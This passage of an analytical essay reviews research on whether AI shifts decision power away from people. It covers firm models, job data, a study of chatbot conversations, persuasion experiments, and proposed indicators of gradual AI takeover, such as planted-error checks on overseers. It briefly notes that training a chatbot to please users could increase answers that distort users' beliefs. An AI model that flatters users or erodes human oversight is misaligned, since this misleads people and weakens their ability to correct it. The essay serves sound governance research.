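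Ide and Talamàs count AI agents among the workers, so "decentralised" does not necessarily mean that human workers make more decisions. In the last row, the firm with 13.3 workers per solver consists of one person supervising AI, with no human subordinates who could gain decisions. Their equations also imply that the least knowledgeable third of people ask an AI agent for help instead of a person. Someone who can solve 30% of problems gets the answers to another 55% from AI and leaves 15% unsolved, so most of the successful decisions in that person's job come from AI.

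If AI can only advise, it never competes with the least knowledgeable people for work, and they gain more than they would from autonomous AI. But total output is lower because some computing power goes unused. A country that kept AI in an advisory role to protect its less skilled workers would therefore produce less than a rival that let AI act autonomously, which is the kind of pressure Kulveit and colleagues have in mind.

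The main model assumes that there is always more useful work than people and computers together can do, so nobody loses their job for good. In an extension that drops this assumption, computing power outstrips the available work and everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed. Garicano (2025) shows in *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*, slides for a talk at the Bank of Spain, that much then depends on whether the AI can act alone. If computing is free and AI is highly capable but can only advise, everyone works with it and wages become more equal. If it can also act alone, there may be nothing left for people to contribute, an outcome Garicano labels "Full dystopia (or utopia?)".

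### Where the two models part

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask who should own a café when the owner has the formal authority to decide what happens there. Ide and Talamàs leave ownership out and ask how people divide up problems. Firms in their model gain nothing from coordinating one site with another, which is the only advantage of central control in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model. They also assume that every firm can rent the same AI on the same terms. If only large companies had the data to make AI useful, Ide and Talamàs's results would probably be closer to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's.

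Both sets of predictions can therefore come true at once. For example, a chain might buy a hundred independent cafés and put one area manager in charge of AI systems that run a dozen of them. The average solver would then support more workers, which Ide and Talamàs call decentralisation. But a hundred owners would have lost the power to decide what their cafés sell, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call centralisation.

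AI can't displace the firms' owners in either main model. Both models describe decision power moving between people, so they can't be used to test the claim that owners themselves will lose effective control because overruling AI would cost them too much.

*AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) assumes that some decisions still need a person. Suppose each worker takes up 10% of a manager's time, so a manager can supervise ten. If AI handles all the routine coordination but important decisions still take 2% of the manager's time per worker, a manager can supervise 50. A firm with 1,000 workers could then go from 100 managers to 20, who would make the important decisions that 100 used to share. If no decision needed a person, there would be no limit on the number of workers per manager.

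The size of that remainder may be the most important number in the argument, and nobody has measured it. Farach cites a 2026 benchmark by Pan and colleagues on choices where work could go in very different directions. AI models chose correctly 62% of the time when the deciding evidence was already available, and 21% when it would emerge only after much more work. Without a human score, we can't tell whether the harder choices needed a person or were close to guesswork for anyone.

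### Work that AI can now do

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to complete, and measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

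In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for the World Bank, Narayanan warns that tests of AI models don't show whether products are useful. That objection is weaker against this index than against an exam, because its projects are work somebody wanted and paid for. The rise also makes it hard to argue that AI's ability to replace skilled people is still distant. But a client had already decided what each project was for and what to pay. The index measures whether AI can replace the freelancer, who usually had little power to make decisions.

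Employment figures show whether employers need fewer people. A study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend predicts (Axios, *1m+ missing jobs*, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The study names AI as a possible cause, but AI is probably not responsible for the whole gap, because interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023 and many technology companies had overhired during the pandemic.

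The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. Garicano cites a similar pattern in a study by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum. In firms that adopted generative AI, junior employment fell mainly through slower hiring, while promotions of existing staff rose. This affects whether people fight back, because workers who lose their jobs together know one another and share a grievance against an employer, while graduates who never got an interview are scattered and few can be sure AI was the reason.

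AI assistants have helped many less experienced people. In experiments covered by Garicano's survey of the evidence, which involved 4,867 software developers, those using an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained more. This fits what Ide and Talamàs predict for AI that only advises, and the fall in junior hiring fits what they predict for basic AI that acts alone. The gains from assistants therefore don't reliably predict what happens once AI can do the whole job.

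### Who decides in firms that use AI

Studies of firms that have adopted AI come closer to measuring decision power, but most count layers of management. Farach reports that Ewens and Giroud (2025) studied more than 3,100 American public companies and found that they had fewer layers after adopting AI. Babina and colleagues (2023) found that firms investing in AI moved to flatter structures, with a smaller share of mid-level and senior employees.

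A flatter firm may have given its workers more decisions, or moved the middle managers' decisions to the top. Suppose a regional manager used to approve discounts above 10%. When the company abolishes the post, it might let sales staff approve their own discounts, send every request to head office, or have an AI system set them. The organisation chart would look the same in all three cases. The study of predictive analytics in American factories did measure who made decisions, which is what matters here, and found fewer left to local managers, but its data end in 2015.

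Data on who adopts AI are slightly more informative about concentration. *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) links surveys of Danish firms to official records and finds that larger firms were more likely to adopt AI and related technologies. If AI makes firms more productive, this pattern could widen large firms' lead, but the finding doesn't show that adoption makes firms grow.

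By changing people's jobs, AI could also change how well they understand policy as voters. Bonomi (2026), in *The Division of Understanding*, models an economy in which people learn much of what they know about public policy at work. A customs specialist may be a good judge of a new inspection rule, but judging a port expansion also requires some knowledge of ships, railways and warehouses, which the people who coordinate these activities are more likely to have. In the model, if AI takes over specialist tasks, more people move into coordinating jobs and voters understand complicated policies better. If it takes over coordination, people end up in narrower jobs and politicians face less demanding voters.

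Firms will choose whichever is more profitable, even when the gain is small and the harm to democracy is larger. This would be a case of prediction (c), in which a change in the economy weakens people's influence over the state. The model's weak point is its assumption about where voters learn. Bonomi has survey evidence that people know more about policies close to their work, but this is only a correlation, and voters also learn from newspapers, friends and now chatbots.

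### Judgments that people hand to chatbots

People can also give up their own decisions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, using software that let them study patterns without reading the messages. Two of Kulveit's co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, worked on the study.

Researchers looked for conversations that could leave a user with false beliefs, with moral judgments that weren't the user's own, or with actions that didn't fit the user's values. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, that rate could still mean tens of thousands of cases daily. The risk was higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Some users asked for the exact words to send to a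 partner, sent them and came back for the next message. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Two further findings are more worrying than the overall rate. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of this risk, so a company that trains its model to please users could make the problem worse. Among conversations that users sent feedback on, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but one possibility is that the kind of people who send feedback changed.

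The study mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what someone did afterwards. It also deliberately excludes much of what people mean by losing power. Asking for advice and losing a skill count only if they distort what people believe or do. A person could show no loss of power by the study's measure and still have no influence over an employer or a government. People can also consult AI without acting on its answers. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) notes that more and more people consult AI about health, law, money and personal matters, but that evidence of actual delegation "remains uneven".

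Sharma and colleagues suggest a possible link between personal and institutional disempowerment. In their account, teams of people and AI will compete with people working alone before AI agents compete with people directly. If those teams win, and their human members mostly pass on what the AI produces, important work could drift away from human values while people still hold all the jobs. Nobody has tested this on real teams.

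### Changing people's minds

A person who makes every decision can still lose influence if someone else can change what that person wants. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donations are stronger evidence than survey answers because donating costs money.

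Secret persuasion seems to work much less well than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla report an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

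This is reassuring about the fear that a company could quietly turn its users against their own opinions during everyday chats, but less so about open campaigns. Fox News, which reached viewers for years, shifted votes by less than one percentage point in the towns that got it. Votes are harder to move than an opinion on a single policy, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. The experiments also didn't let rival AI systems argue with each other, as rival campaigns would. Persuasive AI may produce more argument if it is available to every side, as competition between printers did, but the German radio stations are the closer precedent if one government or company controls it.

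### Governing and completing a task

In November 2026, AI companies argued publicly over whether people should hand decisions to AI. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. The article also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not name Anthropic but supported keeping people in charge. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

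According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction makes sense for a single car, whose passenger still chooses the destination, but it is harder to apply to a system that makes many decisions affecting other people. Assessing one benefit claim is a task, but an AI system that assesses every claim in a country and interprets the rules wherever they are unclear has a large part in governing, even though nobody voted to let it govern. Kulveit and colleagues fear this route, in which people delegate one reasonable task after another. The distinction could still work if people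 set the rules, can understand how the system applies them, and can change them without too much difficulty. Researchers can measure whether those conditions hold, whereas the executives' statements are evidence only of what each of them wants to be seen to support.

### Indicators that would show a shift

Researchers have measured which projects AI can complete, which jobs employers no longer fill and which opinions a chatbot can change, but they have hardly begun to measure who makes decisions. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux discusses how people would notice if they were losing the ability to shape their future. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) notes that there are no widely accepted metrics for this, and proposes counting "decisive coalitions", the groups whose agreement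 is enough to settle a question.

Suppose a committee of five approves loans by majority vote. Any three members can decide a loan, and there are ten possible groups of three. When all the members are people, all ten groups are entirely human. If AI systems replace two members, only one group is entirely human, but every group still includes a person. If AI systems replace a third member, they can approve a loan that both remaining people oppose. A count of human members would fall gradually, even though the most important change happens all at once with the third replacement.

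Voting rules show only who has formal authority, as Moon and Boudreaux recognise when they warn about AI that controls the agenda. If an AI system chooses which 50 of 5,000 applications a committee sees, even an all-human committee decides very little. Useful indicators therefore have to cover what happens before and after the vote.

| Indicator | What would suggest that people are losing decision power | What would count against it |
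|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that overseers catch | The share caught falls year after year | It holds steady as the workload grows |
| Options AI discards before anyone sees them | People would have chosen many of them | People who check a random sample nearly always agree |
| A fixed list of decisions, followed over time | AI or a smaller group now settles the important ones | The same people still settle them |
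| Time needed to restore human decisions | It lengthens as trained staff leave | Regular drills keep it short |
| Influence of occupations that AI has replaced | They lose pay, seats and favourable laws compared with similar groups | They keep them for decades |

The first indicator uses deliberately wrong recommendations because the rate at which people overrule AI can mislead. Suppose a system's error rate drops from 8% one year to 2% in a later year, and staff catch half the errors in both years. The share of decisions they overrule falls from 4% to 1%, which looks like a loss of control even though they are just as careful as before. If the office plants 100 errors each year and staff catch 50 both times, the result shows that their vigilance hasn't changed. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and somebody has to cancel them before they harm anyone.

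The fixed list should include decisions of different importance, such as hiring a clerk, closing a branch and changing the rules the AI follows. It should also record who can switch the system off and whether anyone has done so. For the fourth indicator, a bank could run one branch without AI for a week every year. Moon and Boudreaux similarly recommend that organisations test whether they could bring back human decision-making. If the week without AI becomes too expensive to hold, that is a sign that the bank can no longer easily reverse its choice to use AI.

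These measures would be far more informative if organisations started recording them before adopting AI. A company with 200 branches could introduce an AI system in 100 of them, chosen at random, and compare how the measures change in the two groups. It could also let the AI act alone in 50 of those branches and only advise in the other 50, which would test the distinction central to Ide and Talamàs's work. An experiment like this would miss effects on the whole economy, and a company has little reason to publish results that embarrass it. Public bodies could more easily be required to publish theirs.

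The last indicator is the most direct test of prediction (b), that people lose decision power when a technology makes them less necessary, but it will take the longest. White-collar workers in the United States are a promising group to follow, because they vote in large numbers, many belong to professional associations, and employers in other countries are adopting AI at different speeds. If their influence over laws and workplaces does not decline where hiring falls most, the dependence premise will look considerably weaker.
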